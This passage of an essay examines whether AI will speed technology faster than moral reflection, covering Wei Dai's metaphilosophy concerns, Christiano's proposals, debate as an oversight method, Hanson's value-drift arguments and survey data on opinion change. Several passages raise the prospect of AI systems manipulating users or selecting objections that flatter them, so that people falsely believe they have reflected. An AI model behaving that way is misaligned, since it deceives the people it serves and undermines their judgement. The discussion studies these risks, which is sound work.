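People could shrink the backlog of moral questions by slowing technology or by speeding up reflection. Wei Dai hoped that AI could help speed up reflection. In his December 2018 posts, he called AI both a danger to human values and a possibly huge opportunity to support moral and philosophical reflection.

AI could have helped several of the people in the earlier examples. The woman who stopped paying for her disabled brother's care had never thought of the drowning child. If she had asked an AI for objections, it could have raised that one immediately, along with the best replies. The woman who gave to a useless charity could have asked an AI what the charity did for the child in the letters. AI could also explain how a choice had worked out for other people, simulate a week of the life someone was considering, or carry proposals between relatives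 who no longer speak. It could warn a user that a choice is likely to change what he cares about, which his friends might not know.

AI might even speed up reflection more than technology, the opposite of what Dai predicts. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought) points out that most philosophy needs no physical experiments. A new drug needs trials on patients and a new power station takes years to build, however clever the designers are, but an argument needs only thought, which AI may supply in enormous amounts.

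This reply works well for drugs and power stations, but addictive games and persuasive media, like reflection, don't need laboratories. Some reflection also has to wait for experience, as it did for Christopher Hitchens.

The philosophers Clay and Ontiveros compare AI's possible effect on philosophy to that of the invention of writing, and argue that philosophers should help develop the AI tools. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, making the subject more dependent on capital. A rich society might then pay for moral philosophy much as it pays for medical research. But most people haven't read the moral philosophy that already exists, so more of it would help them only if it reached them when they had a decision to make.

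### One request, handled twice

A hospital doctor can't sleep after her patients die, and hears of a new drug that dulls grief. She asks her AI to help her decide whether to take it, and to order it if she should.

An AI that only carries out requests compares her symptoms with the manufacturer's criteria, finds that she qualifies, checks for interactions with her other medicines and places the order, all in ten minutes. She has no complaint, but the AI has decided whether she should take the drug by considering only the wish she came with, which was to stop feeling awful.

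An AI that is good at helping people think begins with the consequences. It tells the doctor that the trials measured sleep and days off work, and that nobody measured whether patients felt cared for. It finds a nurse who thinks grief makes her check the charts twice, and a surgeon who says grief made him drink. It drafts two letters to a dead patient's family, one in the way the doctor writes now and one in the way she might write after a year on the drug, and tells her that the second is a guess. Her husband wants her to take the drug. With her permission, the AI talks to him too and learns that his concern is how withdrawn she is at weekends, which a different rota might fix. It warns her that in six months the drug will have altered the feelings she uses to judge it, and suggests that she write down now what would make her stop and give the page to a colleague. She decides to try the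 drug for six weeks, and the AI orders it.

The warning is the easiest part to get right, because the AI has to predict only that her standards will change, not whether the new ones will be worse. The objections are harder, because the AI picks two out of the hundreds it could show her, and she can't see the ones it left out. If it picks the ones that will please her, she may be worse off than with the form-filler, because she will believe she has thought the matter through.

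### Christiano's four measures

In the discussion of Dai's December 2018 posts, Rohin Shah hoped that training the people who supervise AI would rid them of the weaknesses Dai had described. Paul Christiano answered that in his own plan for building AI, some people train the AI and others use it. A company can carefully choose and prepare the trainers, but it can't replace the users with better-trained ones, because the AI exists to get the users what they want. He suggested four measures for the users.

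Researchers could learn more about how to deliberate well, which pressures corrupt values, and how to avoid them. AI will eventually do far more of this work than people can, but Christiano thought a lot of damage could happen before then. Developers could also build AI that is better at helping people clarify what they really want. He worried that, in the interim, AI designed by people might be much better at manipulating users than at helping them in this way.

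His third measure was to change institutions, policies and surroundings, especially for users who have no strong views about how their own preferences change. He thought the default settings that designers choose for potentially manipulative products might make a huge difference to how humanity's values evolve. Lastly, people could try to give the very wise more influence, for example by helping them gain resources or earn trust.

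Changing defaults looks like the most useful of the four against gradual corruption, because it reaches people who never ask for help. If the boy's game stopped at ten every evening unless he changed a setting, he might still be playing football. Giving wise people more influence works only if somebody recognizes them, and a society whose values are drifting may admire people whose values have drifted too.

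### Small questions and opposing advocates

Better AI advice is useful only if people can judge it, and researchers hoped that two methods would make this easier. One is factored cognition, which splits a hard question into parts small enough for a person, or an AI imitating one, to answer separately. The doctor's question might become fifty smaller ones about the trials, her colleagues and her duties. A sceptic could then check any part instead of trusting a single overall judgement. The other method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and each tries to convince a human judge. Researchers hoped that people could recognize a flaw once an opponent pointed it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

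Debate has a counterpart in the theory of computation. A claim wins a debate of *k* moves if

∃*m*₁ ∀*m*₂ ∃*m*₃ … *V*(*m*₁, …, *mₖ*) = accept

In words, the defender has an opening move such that, whatever the critic answers, the defender has a reply, and so on until the judge *V* accepts the claim. The judge must be able to check the exchange quickly. With one move, the exchange is a proof that the defender supplies and the judge checks. Each extra move probably lets the judge settle a wider class of problems. Computer scientists call this series of classes the polynomial hierarchy.

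Dai worried that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up thinking about problems low on this ladder. Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof and perhaps a couple more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. But he thought that perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question.

The argument about the disabled brother shows how this could happen. The defender says the woman owes nothing because she never agreed to pay. The critic brings up the drowning child. The defender replies that a rescue takes a minute and this care will take forty years. The critic answers that parents owe decades of care to a disabled child, although they never agreed to the disability. If each move seems decisive when the judge hears it, whether the woman has to go on paying depends on whether the debate ends after the defender's move or the critic's.

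### Building a moral adviser

By 2026 some philosophers were building systems of this kind. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype that he and Ontiveros are developing to give decision-makers philosophical judgement quickly. For each argument, the system records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Objections can target that claim as well as the premises. Later inquiries can build on the record or challenge it. For now the prototype covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

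Pensatura uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to test some of its arguments. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. The argument that persuaded the woman to stop paying would pass this check, because if nobody can owe a duty they never agreed to, and she never agreed, then she owes nothing. A written record would still have helped her by showing her which premise to doubt.

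AI may need to reason well about such questions even if nobody wants a moral adviser. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) holds that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. He does not think this means building AI that we would trust to become dictator of the universe. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: To orient ourselves in thinking* makes a more modest proposal, based on the moderately complex language work that existing models can reliably repeat many thousands of times. The doctor's AI was mostly doing this kind of work when it read the trials and collected objections.

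### Dai's objection from metaphilosophy

Dai doubts that anyone could train or check such an adviser reliably, because nobody can say what makes philosophical reasoning correct. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he divides this reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both based on what one has considered so far.

Developers might train an AI to imitate people's evaluations and then have it search for the arguments that score highest. This leaves out the other two activities, coming up with new ideas and changing how one thinks, which Dai thinks machine learning may be unable to capture. There are too few examples of the first, and nobody can observe the second. A philosopher may have worked on personal identity for thirty years and published nine papers, but the papers don't record whatever now makes him distrust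 a certain kind of argument. Dai allows that searching for high-scoring arguments might work, but he can't see how anyone could be confident that it would. The search would also repeat the problem in the charity example, where a wide search found the options the woman had misjudged.

He compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise answers it has already printed. It counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is the last. Aristotle's defence of slavery, for example, must have looked settled to many of his readers. An AI trained on human reasoning so far might agree with people on every question they test and then disagree with them on the next one.

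Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) makes a more everyday comparison. Image generators of the time could draw a fine landscape but gave people six fingers, because hands take many positions and were often tiny or half hidden in the training pictures. Dai thought this problem was not very hard, because anyone can spot a bad hand, people understand the anatomy, and developers can take more photographs. Philosophy has a similar shortage of good data but none of these advantages. He later noted that AI had become much better at hands, as one would expect from his explanation.

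A commenter thought Dai had treated two different problems as one. Good philosophy may already exist in libraries but be hard to pick out, or people may not understand what good philosophy is well enough to know whether it exists. Dai gave some weight to both possibilities. In the first case, developers can pay philosophers to identify the good work, but in the second, paying them would mostly give the AI a record of their disagreements.

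Dai would like people to understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics and science, so that they could teach an AI to do it and let the AI work out what is good. Shah was doubtful, because thousands of years of effort to say what is good had produced little consensus. Dai answered that people had put much less effort into metaphilosophy, the question of what doing philosophy consists of, so it might be easier than it looked. But he has also suggested that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which may take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics.

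### Whether people can manage without a theory

One reader of the comparison with hands asked why AI wouldn't become good at philosophy by default as it learned from existing books and from people's ratings of its answers. The reader also thought people would notice if AI was bad at philosophy and would not hand it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. The reader saw philosophy that only looks good as one case of a general problem, which also includes economic policies that only look good. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He was more worried that people would use AI to lock in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology, or that AI would persuade them with bad arguments they couldn't answer. He was uncertain about many of the reader's other points, and thought this uncertainty left a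 lot of room for risk.

Bentham's Bulldog also thinks skill at philosophy might come by default, because evolution never selected people for it and they acquired some anyway. In case it doesn't, he proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the graders agree with the conclusions. This should produce AI that reasons somewhat better than the graders, which then grades the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. That seems true of people, since many readers can tell that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher but few could have written his books.

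However, a long ladder depends on every generation of AI grading the next one well. If each has a 90% chance of doing so (an invented figure), and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 35%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, was sceptical that AI systems evaluating each other would work as well as the plan requires. Adelstein suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions on which they converge. This would catch errors confined to one ladder, but not an error that all the systems had learned from the same books.

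Adelstein considers another plan, arguably the most promising, from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason by different rules, some giving more weight to intuition, for example, and others to simplicity. They would find out which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust it on questions without them. This is a sensible test of reasoning methods, but it may not test the moral assumptions a system starts from. Two systems might forecast elections equally well even if one assumes that a fish's pain matters and the other assumes it doesn't. Adelstein concedes that finding the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions,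 and thinks AI would probably get closer than people do even if it didn't find them. He doesn't say when, so even if he is right, world-changing technology could arrive long before AI that can give good moral advice.

Others would accept less than the right answer. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and comparing them with each other and with people reasoning in protected conditions. People would then act only on answers that most of the models rated acceptable and not disastrous. Dai objected that the models might all fail on a class of questions that nobody had thought of and so nobody would test. He is right that the comparison guarantees nothing, but it might still have stopped the woman from acting on the first argument she heard.

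A definition of good reasoning would make this easier. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines wisdom roughly as the ability to predict what will happen to someone who relies on a given rule of thumb, and argues that superhuman AI would have it. But people can agree about what a rule will lead to and still disagree about whether that is good.

Moorhouse also interviewed Dai for Forethought in 2026. They discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions. Institutions can help people who will never agree about God share a country, but they work less well when the dispute is over who belongs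 to them, as it would be if software copies asked for the vote. Dai has said elsewhere that he wants a solution so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it, though most institutions need far less agreement than that.

One newsletter writer, chelsea (2026), thought the interview took for granted moral realism, the view that moral questions have right answers whatever anyone thinks. chelsea compared morality to problems that no computer can finish, for which programmers still find good-enough answers. But programmers can usually measure how good such an answer is, for example by the length of a delivery route, and there is no agreed way to measure how good a view about what we owe to animals is. Another forum contributor argued that if there is no correct way to do philosophy, people have even more reason to decide which ways they endorse before they delegate it to AI.

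Dai's objection is strongest against an AI that tells people which moral argument is best. It is much weaker against an AI that reports what a trial measured, because the doctor can look that up. An AI that chooses which objections to show her falls somewhere in between, and people could reduce the danger by consulting several advisers or asking what each one had left out.

### When nobody asks

The doctor got this help because she asked whether she should take the drug. If she had told an instruction-following AI to order it, the AI would have done so, perhaps after checking the dose. The people who most need to reflect may be the least likely to ask. The boy with the game doesn't wonder whether he should go back to football, and someone whose values have already changed may see nothing wrong with the new ones.

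Developers could have AI offer such help unasked. Under OpenAI's new Spec, a model may already point out that the user could regret an angry email. This remark is hardly disobedience, and Seth Herd's good employee would probably make it. An AI that insisted on a week's delay would follow instructions much less closely, and one that refused to act until it was satisfied would no longer be obedient in any ordinary sense. Stronger interventions protect more people, but they give more power to whoever decides which requests need a second thought.

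In the 2018 thread, Shah considered a strong version of this reply, in which an AI would learn from highly trained supervisors to ask whether people were ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai pointed out that this would make the supervisors gatekeepers, and that their power might corrupt them. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out.

Users would stay in charge if they could switch the help off, but the boy would do so the first evening it interrupted his game. If he couldn't, the AI would no longer be obeying him. His parents could control the setting while he was fifteen, but anyone who controlled it for an adult would take away some of that adult's authority over the AI. The developer's motives matter too. Christiano imagined the person training the AI as something like a Google engineer, and the user as a visitor to Google's website.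 A company that earns more the longer people play has little reason to suggest they stop.

Asking people in advance would fit obedience better. When someone first sets up an AI, it could offer to warn them before any choice likely to change what they care about. If they accept, the AI is following their instruction each time it warns them. Many might accept, if Shah is right that people find it easier to agree to rules that bind only their future selves. But an obedient AI would also have to let them cancel the instruction, and after two years on the drug the doctor might do so without regret.

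## The reply that values would drift without AI too

Slowing AI down, or using it to help people think, makes the most sense if drift caused by AI is a special danger. Robin Hanson, the economist who attacked the long reflection, doubts that it is. He thinks people's values would soon change beyond recognition even without AI, and that most fear of AI is really fear of the future.

### Hanson's case

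Hanson made this argument in April 2023, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Even without AI, he wrote, "our default future was never going to be aligned". He gave three premises:

1. Human culture is very flexible, so people brought up differently hold very different values.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, and roughly as fast as technology and the economy.
3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

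Together these imply that our descendants will soon differ greatly from us in values, beliefs and behaviour. If the change comes fast enough, some of them will be alive while we are, in conflict with us and more powerful than us.

Hanson was answering people who fear AI with goals of its own, but his premises also apply to obedient AI. If values change about as fast as the economy does, anything that made the economy grow very fast would cause the drift that Wei Dai expects from obedient AI.

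The same year, Hanson recorded conversations about this with several people, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson gave examples of past change: we no longer worship ancient gods, we talk back to our elders, and we care more about romance than about duty to our families. He thinks circumstances caused most of this. Farming made people adopt values that foragers had not needed, and wealth has since reduced the pressure to keep them. People now accept hierarchy and obedience at work, as farmers did, but live more like foragers outside work, with more travel, art and casual sex.

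The AI researcher Katja Grace suspected that despite these changes, some core values, such as wanting to experience happiness, had hardly changed. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't reliably tell which of their values are basic. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop if people still liked music, and the loss of music if people still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. That is fair, but it gives little guidance to people who don't know whether they value a particular song or music in general.

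Hanson also thinks arguments do little to change values. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he wrote that rapid changes in cultural norms "are not mostly driven by reason". Zvi Mowshowitz, in a conversation with Hanson, objected that arguments were an important force for him. If Hanson is right, societies have changed their values with little help from moral philosophy, so it may matter less if moral philosophy falls behind.

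However, moral reflection includes experience as well as argument, and experience can fall behind technology too. A man who stops objecting to gay marriage after his nephew comes out has learned something, even if he has heard no new argument.

The premise about a fiftyfold speed-up is the most doubtful. Almost nobody denies that values would keep changing without AI, but Hanson's argument requires them to change very fast, which would take some other source of enormous growth. He relies on past trends and theories of growth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told him that it was hard to imagine technology advancing without ever moving towards AI. If Aaronson is right, a world that kept AI out would probably have to hold back much other technology too, and its values might drift at roughly the present speed.

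Hanson would mind very different successors less than most people do. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that future AI systems are literally our descendants, and that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He wrote that natural selection does not favour people who put their own generation ahead of later ones. This may explain which attitudes will spread, but it gives people little reason to adopt them. Natural selection also favours men who father as many children as possible, but few men treat that as a reason to do so.

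### Who does the adapting

As Lantz paraphrases him, Hanson told Mowshowitz that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, whereas it took 1,000 years to double a few hundred years ago and 250,000 years to double 20,000 years ago. Hanson thought it could double every year and we would still be adapting, because our ability to adapt is one of the limits on how fast things can change. He also thought most change now happens out of sight, while the same rate of change was more disruptive a hundred years ago because it moved people from the country to the cities.

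If the economy doubled every year, it would grow as much in less than seven years as it now does in a century. Mowshowitz thought people were barely coping with the present rate, and asked whom Hanson meant by "we". Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy were.

This makes his claim much easier to defend but much less reassuring. The British cotton industry adapted successfully to the power loom, but many handloom weavers did not and sank into poverty. An economy adapts if the firms that keep up replace the ones that don't, and this can happen while most of the people in it understand less every year about what is happening to them.

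The same applies to values. Suppose obedient AI runs most businesses, and the people who prosper are those who let it decide quickly and rarely ask it to wait. Their habits will suit the new economy because those habits are why they prospered in it. A schoolteacher who wants 20 years to decide what she thinks of brain implants is not a dominant actor. If the economy doubles every year, it will be about a million times larger by the time she decides. She will still have some influence if her savings have grown with the economy, which Paul Christiano wanted obedient AI to arrange. If they haven't grown, she will have almost no influence.

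Even Hanson didn't claim that fast change would be safe for the people it overtakes. He hoped that older minds might retire peacefully to the margins and live on their investments, but he conceded in the same essay that such hopes are "far from assured" if culture changes as much in a decade as it now would in a thousand years.

The historical argument that culture keeps pace with the economy also has a weakness. For nearly all of the 100,000 years in Hanson's second premise, the economy took many lifetimes to double. Children could grow up with slightly different values from their parents, and nobody had to change much as an adult. People have lived through several doublings only in roughly the last century, so history offers very little evidence about whether values can keep up with an economy that doubles every year.

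### Hanson's later worry about cultural drift

Hanson had earlier diagnosed a fear of the future in other people, but in 2024 he became alarmed about drift himself. *My Culture Posts*, his list of writings on the subject, begins with *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay of 11 April 2024. In January 2025 he published a post called *Fear Change*.

Hanson compares cultures with species. Badly adapted species die out, and better adapted ones replace them. The same used to happen to cultures, because there were a great many of them, and famine and war destroyed those with harmful habits. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, reports his view that there are now far fewer cultures, that famine and war select among them much less, and that changes now happen inside them. A large culture can therefore adopt harmful norms and keep them for a long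 time before a rival displaces it.

Falling birth rates are his main example. A society comes to admire long education and demanding careers, so couples marry later and have one child, each for sensible reasons. But if all the neighbouring societies admire the same things, none grows at the others' expense, and they all shrink.

In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson says he has lost his trust in a culture he deeply loved. In October 2026 he warned on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. He has not turned against AI, though. He titled a September 2026 post *Don't Other AIs*.

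In 2023 he thought change would not outrun adaptation, but a year later he thought modern culture was failing to adapt. Both could be true if the first view applies to firms and the second to basic norms. Firms adapt quickly because they are numerous and go bankrupt. Basic norms about children, status or authority adapt slowly because they belong to whole civilizations, which are few and fail slowly. The economy could then double every year while society's norms went badly wrong.

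Hanson considers a norm harmful if it makes the culture that holds it shrink or collapse, while Dai considers a value corrupt if people would reject it after careful reflection. A cruel empire that conquered its neighbours and whose people raised large families would do well by Hanson's standard and badly by Dai's. But both think change has become too fast for the process that used to correct it, which is competition between cultures for Hanson and reflection for Dai.

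Speed matters in Hanson's version because harmful norms are harder to identify when norms change quickly. Suppose a harmful norm takes 100 years to ruin a society that adopts it. If the society changes one major norm each century, the damage appears before the next change, and its neighbours can see what went wrong. If it changes ten, it has adopted nine more by the time the damage from the first appears, and nobody can easily tell which one caused it.

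Survey evidence complicates his claim that cultures are merging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. The countries' average answers moved apart over that period, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

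This suggests that more variety remains than Hanson allows, although values might converge within a worldwide elite while national averages diverge. Countries with similar incomes per head tended to hold similar values throughout the period, which fits his claim that values follow the economy. But computers, mobile phones and the internet reached most of these countries within the same 40 years without producing the same values, so technology alone doesn't determine what people value.

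### How technology changes what people think is right

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the classic account of values falling behind in his book *Social Change* (1922). He separated material culture, such as tools and factories, from the customs, laws and beliefs that people use to adapt to it. When material culture changes first, the rest stays the same for a while, a delay he called cultural lag.

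Factory accidents were one of his examples. By about 1870 machines were injuring many American workers, but the law came from a time of small workshops, and an injured worker usually had to prove that his employer was at fault. Most states passed laws for automatic compensation only after 1910, around 40 years later.

Ogburn's example is clearer than many moral questions, because a worker who has lost a hand and received no compensation is plainly badly off. It is harder to say when people's views on sex or ageing have caught up with technology. Technology also doesn't always change first. Ogburn allowed in a later essay that any part of a culture could change before another part connected with it.

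Lag describes the delay, but it doesn't explain how a machine changes anyone's moral views. The philosopher John Danaher and the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, distinguish six ways. Technology can:

- give people new options;
- change what a decision costs them;
- make new relationships possible;
- change the burdens and expectations within a relationship;
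- change the balance of power within it;
- change how people perceive a situation, through new information or new metaphors.

The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, shows how several of these can work together. It gave young women an option they controlled themselves. It made sex before marriage less risky, which removed one practical reason for condemning it. It also changed what couples expected of each other, since a woman could now plan for years of training and a man could no longer assume that a pregnancy would decide whether they married. People gradually came to think about sex and having children separately.

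The law and public opinion both lagged behind the pill. The Supreme Court protected married couples' right to use contraception in 1965 and extended it to unmarried people in 1972. In the General Social Survey, which has polled American adults for decades, 29% said in the early 1970s that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all". The figure reached 58% only in 2010–12, half a century after the pill was introduced (Twenge et al., 2015).

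It isn't certain how much of this the pill caused. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) compared American states that gave young single women access to it at different times, and found that earlier access went with later marriage and more women training for professions. Caitlin Myers (2017) re-examined the state laws and attributed much of the effect on marriage and motherhood to legal abortion instead. Both studies measured what women did, so they are only indirect evidence of what people thought was right.

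Institutions also affect how quickly change spreads. In an interview with Murilo Vilaça and Murilo Karasinski (2023), Danaher said Ireland had moved away from the conservative Catholic morality of his parents' youth in about 50 years. He noted that a simple majority of Irish voters can amend their constitution, whereas Americans need very large majorities to amend theirs. Two countries could therefore face the same technology and have similar debates, but one could take much longer to act on its conclusions.

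### How fast values change, and in whom

A society's values can change because people change their minds, or because old people die and young people with different views replace them. Rohin Shah wondered whether moral progress depends on new generations.

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested how often adults really change. They examined answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey's 2006 to 2014 panels, in which interviewers questioned the same Americans three times, two years apart.

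People's answers often varied, but an answer can vary because someone is tired or was never sure. Interviewing people three times helped to separate this kind of variation from real change. Suppose a woman says in 2006 that divorce should be harder to get and in 2008 that it should be easier. If she has changed her mind, her 2010 answer should be closer to her 2008 answer than to her 2006 one. If she only wavered around a settled view, her 2006 answer should predict her 2010 answer as well as her 2008 answer does.

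The results on most questions fitted settled views better than lasting change. Lasting change still occurred, somewhat more often among younger people, and more often in public behaviour and beliefs about prominent issues than in private attitudes. In 2021 the same two researchers applied a different statistical method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence for settled views.

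These studies followed each person for four years in one country, during a period without any enormous upheaval. They show that adults seldom change much in ordinary times, but not whether the same adults would change if their circumstances did.

Generational replacement can change public opinion only so fast. If adult life lasts about 60 years and the population is steady, roughly one adult in 60 dies each year and a new adult takes their place. Even if everyone who died opposed something and every new adult favoured it, support would rise by only 1.7 percentage points a year. With a more ordinary gap, such as 20% support among those who die and 80% among new adults, it would rise by one point a year.

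Some of the best-known changes in American opinion can be compared with this limit. The figures on marriage come from the polling company Gallup:

| Opinion | Start | End | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of marriage between black and white people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | 1.4 |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 29% (early 1970s) | 58% (2010–12) | About 0.7 |
| Same-sex marriages should be legally valid | 27% (1996) | 71% (2023) | 1.6 |

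Even under impossibly favorable conditions, generational replacement could have raised support for same-sex marriage only slightly faster than it actually rose, so many living people must have changed their minds. Dawn Michelle Baunach (2011) used the General Social Survey from 1988 to 2006 to separate change within groups of people born at the same time from change due to younger groups replacing older ones. She estimated that roughly two-thirds of the rise came from change within the groups.

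This is the best evidence for Hanson's confidence that people adapt. Millions of adults revised a strong moral view within 20 or 30 years. But this was a single question that anyone could understand, and the whole country argued about it for years. Most people could also picture the new arrangement because they already knew what marriage was. Even at that speed, opinion would move only 16 points in ten years.

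### A century of technology within one generation

Suppose a century's worth of technology arrives in ten years. Over an ordinary century, nearly all adults are replaced by people who grew up with whatever their parents found strange. Only about one adult in six is replaced in ten years, and the rest formed most of their views before any of the new technology arrived.

If Kiley and Vaisey's results carry over, most of those five will keep the values they had. This is partly good news, because it counts against the fear that AI could quickly change everybody's values. A woman of 50 who thinks that promises matter will probably still think so at 60, however persuasive her AI is. We can't assume the same for drugs or brain implants that altered desires directly, since nobody has surveyed people who use them.

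But settled values can fail without becoming corrupt, because they may not answer new questions. The same woman may know what she thinks about promises between people but not whether a promise to a software copy of her late husband binds her. She and others her age will still vote on the question. The evidence that adults' values are stable therefore suggests that those values are less likely to be corrupted, but also that societies are more likely to decide new questions using values formed before those questions arose.

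Children are more exposed. Two sisters born nine years apart in such a decade would grow up in surroundings as different as those of girls born 90 years apart now. The younger would take for granted things that nobody had had time to judge, and her parents would have very little relevant experience to pass on. If people form most of their views before adulthood, whoever designs the AI that children talk to could affect a society's later values more than any amount of persuasion aimed at adults.

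The economy would still have dominant actors that adapted, because AI systems don't take 20 years to grow up and a company can replace one overnight with a better-suited version. Hanson could be right that an economy doubling every year would adapt, even if hardly any of the people in it did. But an obedient AI would work for the people who hadn't adapted, or for the few who had.

Living people might also change their views faster than the surveys suggest, because they couldn't ignore a decade like this one the way most Americans could ignore same-sex marriage. A great shock may change views that stay the same over four quiet years. But people under such pressure might change hastily and copy whoever seemed to be succeeding. That would count as adaptation in Hanson's sense whether or not they endorsed it later.

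### Whether the speed matters

Hanson's strong claim is that values will drift whatever we do. People sometimes use it to support a weaker claim, that the speed of the drift doesn't much matter. But speed can still matter when change is inevitable. Prices rise in nearly every country in nearly every year, yet a pensioner is hurt far more by inflation that makes her savings worthless in a month.

In Lantz's account, Aaronson made speed the central issue. He thought people would accept a change of 1% in each generation, even if the changes eventually produced a very different world, but not an abrupt replacement. One of his reasons was that people have less chance to influence what replaces them after an abrupt change. Parents who dislike the way things are going can still teach their children, who keep some of what they learn, but nobody can bring up a successor who arrives fully formed.

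Grace suggested delaying change to gain more control over future values. Hanson thought a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He compared it to spending 20 years, starting in 1960, thinking about computers before building any, which would have taught people very little. This is a good point about computers, but a delay can leave room for trials, as in the earlier example of the town with brain implants.

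Carlsmith grants Hanson's facts for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. If future people's values would drift until the world they made was worthless from our point of view, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it, with or without AI. He still wants to leave room for moral progress rather than fix today's values in place, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations. He also suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancients would be by us if they thought it over. But the fact that values would drift without AI doesn't make drift from AI acceptable.

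Hanson's reply does change how much of the drift we should blame on AI. In the earlier toy model, each step kept 98% of the overlap with previous values. A society that takes one step a decade has 82% overlap left after a century. If AI makes it take ten steps a decade, it has 13% left, and AI is responsible for nearly four-fifths of the loss. After a thousand years the slow society also has 13% left and the fast one has practically none, so most of the loss would have happened without AI.

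That calculation supports Hanson only if nothing pulls values back. With the natural pull described earlier, the fast society settles at a much lower overlap than the slow one, and the gap between them never closes. Hanson thinks human values could change to any degree given enough time, so he would expect no such pull. Grace suspects that people share a core that hardly changes. If that is right, the damage from speed would be permanent.

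## Does AI speed up technology more than moral thinking?

The speed of change matters most if technology advances faster than moral thinking. In 2018 Wei Dai expected obedient AI to cause this by default, and gave reasons but no measurements. Researchers have since tested AI on technical work and philosophy, so parts of his premise can now be checked against evidence.

### Why AI learns checkable things first

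Developers have recently improved AI largely by letting it practise. A model attempts a programming problem many times, a computer tests each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed. The same method works in mathematics, where software can check a final answer or a formal proof.

Nobody can write an automatic test for whether a woman may stop paying for her disabled brother's care. Developers can ask people to grade the model's arguments instead, but grading is slow and the graders disagree. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated objections to philosophical positions, and even a short objection usually took them 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person about 80 years of full-time work, while a computer can easily run a million short programming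 tests in a day.

Companies also have less reason to pay for progress in philosophy. One forum contributor argued that automating science and technology is more directly profitable, although companies might start to care about philosophy if unsolved philosophical problems delayed their other work.

Dai's version of the argument uses the polynomial hierarchy, the ladder on which each rung adds a round of debate. Suppose an engineer asks AI to design a footbridge that weighs less than ten tonnes and can carry 200 people. Finding a design may be hard, but anybody with the right software can check it, so this problem is near the bottom of the ladder. Designing a lock that no burglar can pick is a rung higher, because whoever checks the design has to consider every possible method of attack.

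Suppose a parliament asks for a fair rule on whether software copies of people may inherit property. A draft is fair only if it survives every good objection. An objection is good only if it has no working answer, and whether an answer works depends on what someone could say against it. On Dai's view, AI would help more with the footbridge than with the rule. He added that people might not know how to state moral questions as problems low on the ladder.

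The ladder is better as an illustration than as a proof, because nobody has shown which rung any moral question is on. AI can also sometimes make progress on a problem that sits on a high rung. Perfect play in chess, on boards of any size, is probably harder than anything on the ladder. Yet in 2017 the program AlphaZero became better than any human player by playing against itself, because every game ended in a clear result that it could learn from. Easily obtained feedback therefore seems to matter more than difficulty, and moral arguments rarely provide it.

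An imbalance between an AI's skills can lead to harm that nobody wants. Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an obedient AI that is very good at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had the weapons, but if several countries have the AI, they will probably get the weapons sooner. A commenter asked whether an AI with a safer mix of skills would acquire the dangerous ones to serve its user better, and Dai agreed that this was a problem.

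### Moral progress that needs no new theory

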